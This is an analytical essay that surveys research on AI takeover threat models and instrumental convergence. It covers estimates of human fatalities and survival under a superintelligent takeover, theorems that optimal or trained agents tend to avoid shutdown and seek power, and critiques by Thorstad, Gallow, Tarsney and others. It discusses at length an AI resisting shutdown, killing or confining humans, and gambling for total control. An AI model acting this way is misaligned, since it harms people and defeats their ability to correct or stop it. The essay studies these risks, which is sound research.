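In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in more detail what share of its resources an AI would need to keep people alive. Preserving Earth as it is would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while the oceans boil would take less, and storing them as computer emulations might take around a trillionth. An agent with a very weak preference for human survival might therefore choose shelters or emulations over preserving Earth.

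Greenblatt also listed cases in which a slight concern wouldn't be enough. The AI might be impatient. If it valued everything half as much for each year of delay, waiting a month would lose it nearly 6% of what it hoped to gain, and a concern worth a billionth of the total would make no difference. Several AIs might be racing for resources, so any that slowed down would lose a large part of its share. Or the AI might never act on such a minor priority, as often happens in human organisations.

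Greenblatt and Christiano both suggest that even if the AI doesn't care about humans, someone else might offer it something in return for keeping them alive, such as an alien civilisation that the AI meets later. They extend this to acausal trade, in which two parties who can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. This differs from selling human labour, so the argument about Freedonia doesn't refute it. It requires that such buyers exist, that they want these particular humans kept alive, and that the AI takes the prospect of a deal seriously.

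Greenblatt put the chance that a small motivation exists at about 85%, and the chance that it would fail for reasons like those above at about 20%, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that it is enough. He called his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. One commenter accepted the reasoning but put the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. In his example, the AI loses one unit of utility for each person it kills and gains a thousand for each star it uses. It would give up to eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people, but it would not give the survivors even one star to use as they liked.

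In all of these scenarios the agent still reshapes the Solar System, even if it leaves a gap in its Dyson sphere for Earth. A slight concern for humans can decide whether people survive, but it does very little to limit what else the agent changes. How much the agent gives up by sparing Earth also depends on what other resources it could use. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light but has about 0.2% of the mass of the planets, so an agent confined to the Solar System and short of building material would give up much more than one that needed only sunlight.

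### If humans could get in the way

Besides occupying resources the agent could use, humans may be able to stop it or build a rival. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and that taking those people apart would be easier than monitoring them forever. MIRI's online supplement to the 2025 book adds that the agent doesn't control how soon a rival could be built, so it might have to act before it is ready.

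Even a small risk of this kind would outweigh the loss of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If humans had a one in a thousand chance of building a rival that took half of everything, the agent would lose an expected 0.0005 of its resources by leaving them free to do so. That is about a million times Earth's share of the Sun's output, and a slight concern for humans would be far too weak to justify the loss.

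However, the agent could keep people alive and guard them. Christiano estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion by spending less than a trillionth of its resources. With the same rival, the expected loss would then be at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about as much as the sunlight. Shulman similarly argued that providing several superintelligent police officers for every human would take few resources. People guarded this way would be alive but would have no control over their future.

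Guarding people takes few resources only for an agent that has already won. A weaker AI may find killing people, or threatening to, the easiest way to win, and Christiano considered this a more likely cause of mass death than indifference. He thought the most likely cause was war between AIs, where a few days' head start could decide who gets what. A rough estimate in Redwood Research's notes is that the takeover itself would kill about 25% of people on average, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. The notes also mention that an AI may need human allies for a while, which would give it a reason to keep people alive.

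The agent would also lose something by fighting. Matthew Barnett, in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, observed that the United States could easily conquer Costa Rica but has no reason to, because it would lose more than it gained even from an easy invasion. Others replied that an AI with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone with almost no effort or loss before anyone had time to resist. If so, the agent would be comparing a very small loss with a very small gain, and even a weak preference about what happens to people could decide whether it attacks.

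## Theorems on how many goals favour keeping options open

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems show whether a single agent with given preferences would take resources. Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, so proving it requires a way to count them. Turner, Smith and colleagues proposed one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), which they presented as the first formal theory of what optimal behaviour tends to look like.

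### The model and its definition of power

The model is a Markov decision process, like Russell's example of the coffee robot. It has a finite number of states, and an action can lead to different ones with different probabilities. A reward function R gives every state a number, and the agent collects the number of each state it visits. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

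R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how patient an agent is. An agent with γ near 0 cares about little beyond the next state, while one with γ near 1 values distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V*(s, γ) be the most that the agent can expect to collect from state s under R. Then

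POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E averages over some probability distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can pick one of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, and one that can pick from five has a power of 5/6, by the same formula as for the reachable outcomes earlier.

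This definition of power doesn't refer to other people, so an agent alone in a building with many rooms can have a lot of it.

### What "most reward functions" means

To count reward functions, Turner and colleagues take any one of them and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. Each shuffle is a permutation. They write A ≥most B if, for every starting reward function, at least as many permutations make A larger than B as make B larger than A. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because it also holds when the two counts are equal.

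Their first theorem compares two states, s and s′. Suppose that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns everything the agent could do from s′ into something it could do from s. In other words, s offers a copy of the options at s′, and possibly more. Then, for every γ,

POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ)

So states with more options tend to give the agent at least as much power. If s also offers an extra option that is uniquely best under some reward function, the reverse is false, so the two states do not tie in every case.

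The second theorem is about actions. Let P(s, a, γ) be the probability that action a is optimal in state s. Suppose that action a leaves the agent with a copy of the options that action a′ would leave it, and that no other action in s leads to the same places. Then, for every γ,

P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ)

Keeping options open tends to be optimal. This needs its own proof, because the action that leads to more power isn't always the one that most goals favour. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that goes north can settle in any of three states, while one that goes northeast can settle in only two of them but gets there sooner. Going north leads to more power (3/4 versus 2/3), but going northeast is optimal with probability 2/3.

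Few realistic environments contain exact copies of this kind. Turner and colleagues therefore prove another version for a completely patient agent, which cares only about its long-run average reward. This version compares the places where the agent could end up, regardless of route. It implies that such an agent tends not to stay forever in any one state if it could stay in others instead. The agent therefore tends to avoid states it can never leave, such as shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour escaping from a nearby ghost, even though most of them are nothing like the game's usual score.

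### Five end states

Suppose a completely patient agent can settle in any of five end states, one of which is shutdown, and its reward function gives them the values 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. These values can be assigned in 120 ways. Shutdown has the highest value in 24 of them, and the agent avoids shutdown in the other 96, or four fifths.

The same is true of each of the other four end states. If one of them is a world full of paperclips, the agent avoids it under four fifths of the permutations. The agent avoids shutdown under most permutations because there are four alternatives, so it doesn't need to dislike being switched off.

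The result also depends on the agent's patience. Suppose one door leads to shutdown and another leads to a corridor, with the other four end states beyond it. An agent with γ = 0 compares only the shutdown state with the corridor, so it chooses shutdown under half of the permutations.

### Agents that are not optimal

No real system finds the optimal policy in a complicated environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the argument needs only a decision procedure that is "retargetable", meaning that changing its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

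Suppose that each setting that makes the procedure choose from set A can be permuted in n ways that make it choose from set B instead, and that no two of these cases produce the same new setting. Then at least n times as many permutations lead to B as to A. In a simple version of Pac-Man, the game can end with the ghost, a cherry or an apple. An agent can assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings in six ways, of which two favour the ghost and four favour fruit. The theorem also covers an agent that picks one of the three endings at random, but not one that heads for the ghost whatever its settings are.

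Ability matters here because a more capable agent is easier to redirect by changing its reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game, an older learning algorithm called DQN never leaves the first room, so changing its reward can't send it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much more of the game, so rewards in other rooms can lead it to them. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so more inclined to seek power.

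The result can reverse if the agent's preferences are about its actions. Suppose an agent playing a game has five possible moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If it assigns values to the moves themselves, four fifths of the permutations of those values make it choose another move and die. Most permutations favour the ladder if the agent assigns values to outcomes instead, because surviving leads to more outcomes than dying does.

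### Agents that have been through training

Developers don't pick goals at random, so a count over all reward functions may not apply to the systems they train. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) counts only the goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. This set, called the training-compatible goal set, can contain goals that nobody intended. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit that training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

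Now suppose the agent enters a new situation where it can choose to shut down and can't return to any state it saw in training. Shuffling the rewards of the new states doesn't affect whether a goal fits the training. If a goal favours shutdown, we can swap the reward for shutdown with that of another state that the agent can keep revisiting. After the swap, the agent would collect the shutdown reward only once but the other reward many times, so it prefers to stay on. With n such states and a patient enough agent, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is again four fifths when n is four.

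Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that this goal is picked at random from those compatible with its training. They also assume that rewards can't be negative, because an agent that expected only negative rewards would have a reason to stop collecting them. The assumption of random choice is the most doubtful. The CoinRun agent, for example, misunderstood its task but went on doing something closely related to what it had practised.

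### Does avoiding shutdown lead to taking over?

Thorstad criticised these theorems in a working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and his 2026 paper raises three challenges to them. One is that the theorems concern the wrong behaviour. A tendency to avoid shutdown explains why people couldn't easily stop an agent that already had goals that would disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that the agent would have such goals. Thorstad adds that seeking power, as Turner and colleagues define it, only means getting into a better position to achieve one's goals, which an agent may do to benefit humanity or save the whales.

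Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents. They wrote that they did not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" power-seeking disempowers others.

A defender can reply that the mathematics applies to more than shutdown. The patient version of the theorem can compare any two sets of end states in which one contains a copy of the other. If taking control of people and resources opens up more end states than leaving them alone, the same count favours taking control. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds the premise that a real agent "can bring about far more outcomes if it gains power".

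This premise is most plausible for an agent that could control everything. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly argues that convergence results are more likely to predict behaviour when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with a small advantage might lose useful partners by trying to take over, while one with complete control could still do most of what it could do before it took over.

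Even complete control closes off some options, though. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who studies decision trees with random utilities and argues that disempowering humans might leave an agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent that had taken over could free people again, but it could no longer bring about a history without a takeover. So Thorstad is right about what the theorems prove. The reply makes a takeover plausible for an agent that could manage one at little risk, if its goals are about the outcomes control would make possible.

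### A closed network of harmless states

Thorstad's next challenge replaces shutdown with what he calls Dreamland, a network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states but can never leave the network. He doesn't specify its size, so suppose it has 20 states and the agent can stay in any of them indefinitely. With the four end states outside, there are 24 in total, and the best one is in Dreamland under 20/24 of the permutations. By the same reasoning that implied agents would avoid shutdown, five sixths of them would now enter Dreamland and stay there forever.

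If this conclusion is right, developers could make agents safe by building them a Dreamland. If it is wrong, that is probably because a sophisticated agent would see that the 20 states are all much the same, in which case counting states is not a good way to predict what agents would choose.

The way out is to count only the differences that the agent cares about:

| How the states are counted | Options outside | Harmless options | Share of permutations that favour a harmless option |
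|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown only | 4 | 1 | 1/5 |
| Dreamland, every state separate | 4 | 20 | 5/6 |
| Dreamland, all its states valued alike | 4 | 1 | 1/5 |

An agent that wants coffee gets no more of it in one dream state than in another. Dreamland is therefore a single option for that agent, and the original count applies again.

This answers the challenge for agents whose goals are about things outside Dreamland, but it also makes the theorems less general. Applying them now requires a judgement about which differences between states an agent's goals are likely to depend on, including differences between the four states outside Dreamland. If the agent doesn't care about those differences either, the four states count as one option against shutdown, and shutdown is best half the time.

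### Does it matter what an agent might have wanted?

Thorstad's remaining objection is to using permutations at all, because an agent acts on the values it has, and shuffled versions of them don't affect what it does. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three quarters of the ways to permute these four values would make a crime the best option. Adding more possible crimes would raise that share, but it would hardly make him more likely to commit one.

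The count would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with the permuted values. Thorstad doubts that this is true of intelligent systems with a reasonable capacity to learn values and reasonably good training. He argues that they would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is the most useful response. Thorstad's upbringing covered situations much like the one with the old lady, so his values are reliable there, as we would expect. An AI system with new abilities may face choices unlike any in its training, and several goals that fit the training could then recommend different actions. Training constrains the system's choices less as situations become less like those it was trained on.

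But this supports only the conclusion that the agent's goal is uncertain. The n/(n + 1) figure also requires all the compatible goals to be equally likely, and nobody has shown that training makes them so. Turner and colleagues themselves noted in 2021 that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so a count that ignores their efforts leaves out relevant information. They added that it may still be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

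### Turner's later reservations

Turner came to doubt an earlier step in the argument, the 2021 paper's treatment of the reward function as the agent's goal. In July 2022 he argued that this is a mistake for systems trained by reinforcement learning. Rewards strengthen some kinds of behaviour in the network and weaken others, but they don't guarantee that it will learn to seek reward. A footnote in his paper with Tadepalli makes the same point.

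He has since said that the 2021 paper makes this mistake "super strongly" and the 2022 paper makes it less strongly. He also thinks optimal policies are a misleading way to think about alignment, although he still likes the original paper within its scope. He hesitated to publicise the 2022 results because he thought they would reinforce misguided worries about utility maximisers.

By 2024 Turner was also concerned about public policy. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he wrote that lobbyists, activists and researchers were asking for policies in Washington, and that some of their proposals seemed to rest on "erroneous or unsound arguments". He mainly criticised a different counting argument, that AI systems will probably deceive their developers because a large number of goals would lead them to do so.

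None of this affects the proofs. If a trained system has a goal that assigns values to outcomes, one can still count that goal's permutations. But counting the reward functions developers might write doesn't show what share of trained systems would seek power, unless one also knows how training turns rewards into goals.

### From survival to a changed world

An agent can avoid shutdown and change almost nothing else. In the five-state example, the four states other than shutdown could be a robot standing in each of the four corners of a room. The robot would stay switched on under four fifths of the permutations, but it would not change the rest of the world under any of them.

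Suppose instead that a patient agent can settle in 100 end states, one of which is shutdown, and that some of the others require large-scale world change. If the agent's goal values each state separately, the counts are:

| End states that require large-scale change | Permutations that favour avoiding shutdown | Permutations that favour large-scale change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0% |
| 10 | 99% | 10% |
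| 90 | 99% | 90% |

The share of goals that favour survival is the same in every row, so we can't infer from it how much the agent would change. The last row may look most realistic for a superintelligent agent, because there are far more ways to rearrange the planet than to leave it roughly as it is. This is the same kind of count that made Dreamland attractive, and it favours large-scale change only if the agent's goals distinguish between many of those rearrangements.

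The table also leaves out what the agent does before it reaches an end state. A robot that only wants to stand in a corner might first have to stop people from switching it off. How much it would change the world in doing so depends on how hard they try and how easily it can stop them, and the theorem about end states covers neither.

Keeping options open can also be a reason to leave things alone. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because a robot that breaks it can no longer reach any state with an intact vase. Similarly, an agent that took the Earth apart would lose every future that required the Earth, so it has a reason to delay irreversible changes, but only until it can reach an outcome it prefers. A completely patient agent still ends up wherever its long-run reward is highest,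 whether or not the Earth still exists.

Finally, the theorems leave out some of the preferences that would limit world change most directly. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* points out that the theorems assume an agent that maximises, or has been trained to maximise, a discounted sum of separate rewards for each moment. If the states describe only how the world is at a given time, this sum ignores how a state came about, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares's additive utility function does. An agent that preferred an untouched forest to an identical one it had cut down and regrown would have a reason to leave the forest standing, but no permutation of those rewards would represent its preference.

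## Agents with randomly chosen preferences

Turner and colleagues counted shuffled versions of a goal. Two philosophers have since treated the agent's utility function as a random draw and calculated how probable it is that the agent will choose a given action. The randomness represents our ignorance of the agent's goals, not how developers choose them. Someone who knows nothing about those goals has no reason to expect the agent to favour one outcome over another. If such an agent would still probably gather resources, that would support instrumental convergence.

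### Gallow's assumptions

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires assign a number to every "world", meaning every way that things could turn out. He makes three assumptions about these numbers:

- They all have the same expected value, μ.
- Each is as likely to lie a given distance above μ as the same distance below it.
- They are independent, so learning how much the agent values some worlds tells us nothing about how much it values the others.

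In this model, a world includes the choice the agent made, so the agent can care about how an outcome came about, which the theorems about end states don't allow. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to stop calculating to dismantle humanity.

The model doesn't choose decisions at random, because Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face. Some of his results hold for every decision, but others depend on which decision the agent faces.

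For all of them, given any two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. This is because moving each value in a set of desires the same distance to the other side of μ, so that μ + 3 becomes μ − 3, gives a new set that is exactly as likely as the old one and reverses every preference. For example, an agent whose only options are to build a power station or not to build it is equally likely to prefer either.

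### Three biases

With three or more options the chances can differ, and Gallow finds three biases.

The agent tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. If an act could lead to many different worlds, its expected utility averages over worlds the agent likes and worlds it dislikes, so the act is seldom the best option or the worst. Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, while two others each have an equal chance of leading to either of two worlds. If the worlds' utilities are drawn from a normal distribution, the certain act is best about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%.

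The agent also tends to keep its desires, though not in every decision. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between prizes a and b, or change them in a way that will make it choose a. Changing them leads to a single world (changed desires and prize a), while keeping them lets it choose the better of two worlds. If the values it assigns to the three worlds are all drawn from the same distribution, there is a two-thirds chance that the best world is one it reaches by keeping its desires. As an exception, Gallow describes an agent that wants to press a button as often as possible, when pressing it changes what the agent wants, so the agent has to change its desires to satisfy them.

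Finally, the agent tends to choose acts that leave it more choices later. Suppose that each day for five days it can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. Monday's prize is its favorite of the five with a probability of 20%, so the agent waits on Monday with a probability of 80%.

These biases only make some acts more likely than others. Gallow points out that someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. He also proves that in a decision between n acts, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts. This minimum applies both to leaving the world alone and to taking it apart. Thorstad adds that an agent could value keeping its options open, but not enough to cause a catastrophe to do so.

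### Why he finds no bias towards survival or resources

Gallow confirms only one of the five items on Bostrom's list, the preservation of goals. He sees no reason to think that gathering resources or developing technology generally leaves less to chance. An agent that improves its own reasoning might leave more to chance, because it can't tell in advance what it will choose once it is smarter. If the agent is highly disruptive, its survival may also make the future less predictable than its death would.

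The bias towards later choices doesn't guarantee survival either. Gallow imagines an agent that can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. More of its possible plans begin with roulette than with safety, so it will probably play. If the game lasts at most two rounds and the value of each possible ending is drawn independently from a normal distribution, the agent plays roulette in the first round about 64% of the time.

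Gallow argues that we can't call the drawbacks of getting resources small without assuming something about an agent's desires, because a drawback is something the agent doesn't want. This is a reply to the objection that a superintelligent agent would collect resources anyway, since getting them would take it so little effort.

### Two objections from the discussion of the draft

A commenter on a draft Gallow posted online objected that none of his models contain anything like resources or technology. The commenter proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers, which the agent can edit over a million time steps. The agent can make small edits from the start, or spend time developing technology that lets it make larger edits later. The commenter expected most agents with random utility functions to develop the technology early.

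Gallow replied that he wanted to prove results about every decision, not just one example. If the agent picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, it is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. He added that the commenter's example involves two opposing biases. More plans begin with developing technology, which makes that choice more likely, but those plans are less predictable, which makes it less likely. He had no idea which bias was stronger.

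The commenter answered that we should ask whether the best plan overall is likely to include the technology, rather than compare two plans at a time. The commenter is right. If one plan does without technology and four equally predictable plans use it, the agent is indifferent on average between any two of them, but the best plan uses technology four times out of five.

Gallow's point about predictability still matters. Suppose ten plans don't use the technology, each with a certain result, and 1,000 plans do. If those 1,000 plans also have certain results, about 99% of agents develop the technology. If each could instead lead to any of 100 different worlds with equal probability, about 99% of agents reject it, again assuming independent normal values.

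Whether uncertainty has this effect depends on the assumption that the values of different worlds are independent, which another commenter under Gallow's draft doubted. Worlds that share features should have similar values. An agent that wants paperclips won't mind being unsure which of 100 factory layouts it will end up with if they all produce the same number of paperclips. It also won't play Russian roulette, because in every version of the future it needs to be alive to make paperclips. Gallow makes his assumptions because he thinks that, given the orthogonality thesis, we shouldn't build in a bias towards particular desires. But a distribution can treat all worlds alike without making their values independent.

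Similarity between worlds can also make a preference for resources almost universal. Suppose an agent cares only about the temperature of a room, which it can set anywhere from 15 to 25 degrees. A better machine would let it choose from 5 to 35. If its utility rises or falls steadily with temperature, it always wants the machine. If it has one favourite temperature, equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 35 degrees, the chance that it needs the machine is only two thirds. So whether an agent wants more resources depends on which features of the world it cares about and whether it always wants more of those features.

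### The timing problem

Goal preservation, the item that Gallow confirmed, has drawn its own objection. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence concerns only means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't fail to take a required means to any goal it has, because by the time the goal goes unachieved, the agent no longer has it.

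For example, suppose an agent can make ten paperclips a day for two days. On the first day it can also change its goal to baking cakes, without slowing down that day's work. If it changes its goal, it will make no paperclips on the second day, but by then it won't want any. Southan and colleagues' view implies that the agent has done nothing irrational.

One reply is that the agent decides on the first day, when it still wants paperclips. If its utility is the total number of paperclips made over both days, keeping the goal is worth 20 and changing it is worth 10. The agent compares the two plans using its first-day utility function, so it keeps the goal.

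This reply works for an agent that cares how many paperclips there will be, whatever it wants when they are made. An agent that cares only about paperclips made today would be indifferent, since it makes ten either way. An agent that wants only to avoid failing at whatever its goal is at the time would also be indifferent. The timing problem therefore shows that the argument for goal preservation must assume that the agent's preferences extend to a future in which it may want something else. Most goals in arguments about world change are of this kind, because large projects take time.

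### Tarsney's four definitions of power

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* is more favourable to instrumental convergence than Gallow's paper, partly because it assumes less. Tarsney also draws the utility function at random, but he doesn't require the values of different outcomes to be independent. He makes three assumptions:

- Swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely utility function.
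- No range of utility functions has a probability of zero.
- An agent that values every outcome equally has a probability of zero.

With the last assumption, Tarsney excludes the indifferent agent, on the grounds that such a system has no final goals and hardly counts as an agent. His results therefore describe what agents with preferences would do, not how many capable systems would have preferences. They still include agents that rank the default outcome first.

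In Tarsney's model, an agent's power depends on the set of lotteries it can bring about. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Tarsney defines four ways one position can give an agent more power than another, and in his first four propositions he states how an agent with randomly chosen preferences would choose between the two positions.

| Definition | The stronger position offers | A random agent choosing between the two |
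|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | every lottery the weaker one offers, and more | is more likely to choose the stronger |
| Interiority | every lottery the weaker one offers, with room to adjust it in every direction | chooses the stronger with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | the same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose the stronger |
| Permuted interiority | the same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | is more likely to choose the stronger |

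Suppose one café serves only coffee and another serves coffee and tea, so the second menu includes the first. An agent that prefers tea goes to the second café. One that prefers coffee can go to either, and tosses a coin to choose. If an agent always prefers one drink to the other, and each is equally likely to be its favorite, it picks the café with more choice three quarters of the time.

Interiority gives a stronger result. Suppose the weaker position leads to each of three outcomes with probability 1/3, and the stronger one also lets the agent move one percentage point of probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent with a preference among the outcomes would use this to make its favourite more likely and its least favourite less likely. If the outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the agent, the stronger position is worth 0.51 and the weaker one 0.5. The agent would accept a risk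 of nearly 2% of the worst outcome to get the stronger position.

Relabelling lets Tarsney compare positions that offer different outcomes, but it weakens the results. In one of his examples, the weaker position gives outcome 1 a higher probability than outcome 2. The stronger position offers two lotteries, both favouring outcome 2. Any agent that prefers the extra lottery would have chosen the stronger position without it, so a random agent is equally likely to choose either position.

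Gallow complained that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If "power" means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, it is useful in the same sense that free birthday candles are. Tarsney accepts that his first two propositions are elementary but thinks they still support several items on Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can choose to do nothing and, with some idealisation, get the same lottery it would get by dying, so survival offers everything that death does, and usually more. Similarly, an agent that receives free information can ignore it, so information never removes an option. Tarsney is less confident about resources, because the claim that they help with every possible end requires a good deal of idealisation.

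Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions about survival mainly because they describe outcomes differently. In Gallow's model, being dead and being alive but doing nothing are different worlds, and the agent might strongly prefer either. Surviving then doesn't offer the same lottery as dying, so inclusion never applies. Tarsney's argument requires the agent to treat the two as the same outcome. That is reasonable for an agent that cares only about paperclips, but not for one that cares about its own survival or about what it does. He leaves preferences about the agent's own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power, for future work.

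### Two positions that no ranking can compare

Even by Tarsney's definitions, we often can't say which of two positions gives an agent more power, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. His fifth proposition is that no definition can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose for all the distributions he allows.

The proof uses two positions, shown here with ten outcomes. In the "remove" position, the agent rules out one outcome, and each of the other nine then has a probability of 1/9. In the "boost" position, the agent chooses one outcome and gives it a probability of 3/12, and each of the others has 1/12.

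An agent that is easy to please might value nine of ten outcomes at 1 and the other at 0, while one that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0.

| Position | Easy to please | Hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one outcome | 1 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |
| Boost one outcome | 11/12 ≈ 0.92 | 3/12 = 0.25 |

The agent that is easy to please removes the one outcome it dislikes. The one that is hard to please boosts the one outcome it likes. If nearly all agents are easy to please, a random agent will probably choose to remove an outcome, and if nearly all are hard to please, it will probably choose to boost one. Both cases treat the ten outcomes alike. (Tarsney's assumptions don't allow every agent to be of one type, but they allow distributions as close to this as we like.)

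So we can't predict an agent's choice just by assuming we know nothing about which outcomes it likes. We also need to know how many outcomes it would be happy with. This limits any forecast based on ignorance alone, and a better definition of power wouldn't change that.

### Why near-absolute power makes prediction easier

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. This removes the difficulty, because no agent can do better than being certain to get its favourite outcome. In the example, absolute power would be worth 1 to both agents.

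Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Suppose an agent can give any outcome a probability of 99%, with the remaining 1% spread evenly over the other nine. This is worth 0.99 to the agent that is hard to please and about 0.999 to the agent that is easy to please, so both would choose it over boosting one outcome. Only the agent that is easy to please would rather remove an outcome, since that gives it everything it wants.

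The two agents differ much more in the risks they would take. Suppose each can either settle for boosting one outcome or try for absolute power, and that a failed attempt is worth 0. The agent that is hard to please tries if its chance of success is above 25%, while the other tries only if its chance is above about 92%.

Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be a better guide to agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to seek it. It would be a much weaker guide in a world like the present one, where many agents have power and even the strongest can't control everything. This supports the first claim about superintelligent agents only if one of them could get far ahead of everyone else.

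An agent can also have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would accept whatever topping anyone suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. An agent has to take power from others only if they want something different and won't give way, and Tarsney has not worked out when this would happen. He also gives no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

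### What it means to promote a goal

Gallow and Tarsney both ask which act has the highest expected utility. Informal versions of the argument more often say that resources would help with, or promote, almost any goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), asks what "promote" means here. He reconstructs Bostrom's argument as follows:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals.
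2. Acquiring extreme levels of physical resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have.
3. Therefore, almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

Sharadin accepts the first premise. For example, opening an umbrella promotes the goal of staying dry, but not if the umbrella is full of holes. He notes that philosophers have long used arguments of this form to reach more cheerful conclusions. On one common reading, Kant argued that people with limited abilities, whatever their goals, have a reason to want a world where others will sometimes help them.

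The second premise depends on what it means for an act to promote a goal. Sharadin considers probabilistic accounts, which explain promotion by how likely the agent is to achieve its goal, and accounts based on how well an act fits the goal. He argues that neither supports the premise and that accepting either weakens the case for worrying about convergence.

An example of Gallow's shows why the choice of account matters. An agent wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has a 90% chance of delivering it on time if it goes straight to the shop, a 50% chance if it first gathers resources, and no chance if it does nothing. Gathering resources therefore "promotes" the goal if we compare it with doing nothing, but not if we compare it with going straight to the shop.

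An expected utility calculation avoids this ambiguity, because the agent compares all its plans and goes to the shop. Sharadin's question is therefore a more serious problem for Bostrom's informal argument than for Tarsney's propositions. As in Thorstad's bank example, an act that promotes one goal may conflict with others. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that even if staying switched on helps an agent with one of its goals, it may not help with its final goals taken together.

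## Goals that a limited amount of resources can satisfy

A preference is satiable if a limited amount of resources satisfies it almost completely. An agent with satiable preferences may still have some use for more resources, but it doesn't value them much. It therefore has less to gain from taking the rest of the world and less reason to risk what it already has.

Let x be the share of all reachable resources that the agent controls, and let u(x) be the most utility it can get from them. The shape of u depends on the agent's final goal and on how much resources help achieve it. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible may be able to make twice as many from twice as much steel, in which case its utility rises in a straight line. An agent that wants to know whether a particular theorem is true has some use for a second computer but hardly any for a billionth computer, so its utility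 levels off as x grows.

### A safe share or a gamble on everything

Suppose an agent has a safe share of 10⁻⁴, or one ten-thousandth of all reachable resources. It can keep this share or try to take everything. If it fails, it ends up with nothing, which is worth zero. The agent gambles if its chance of success, p, satisfies

p × u(1) > u(10⁻⁴)

| How utility grows | u(x) | Safe share | Everything | Gambles if p is above |
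|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Logarithmic | ln(1 + x/10⁻⁶) | 4.62 | 13.8 | 0.33 |
| Levelling off | x/(x + 10⁻⁶) | 0.9901 | 0.999999 | 0.9901 |
| Capped | x/10⁻⁶ up to a maximum of 1 | 1 | 1 | Never |

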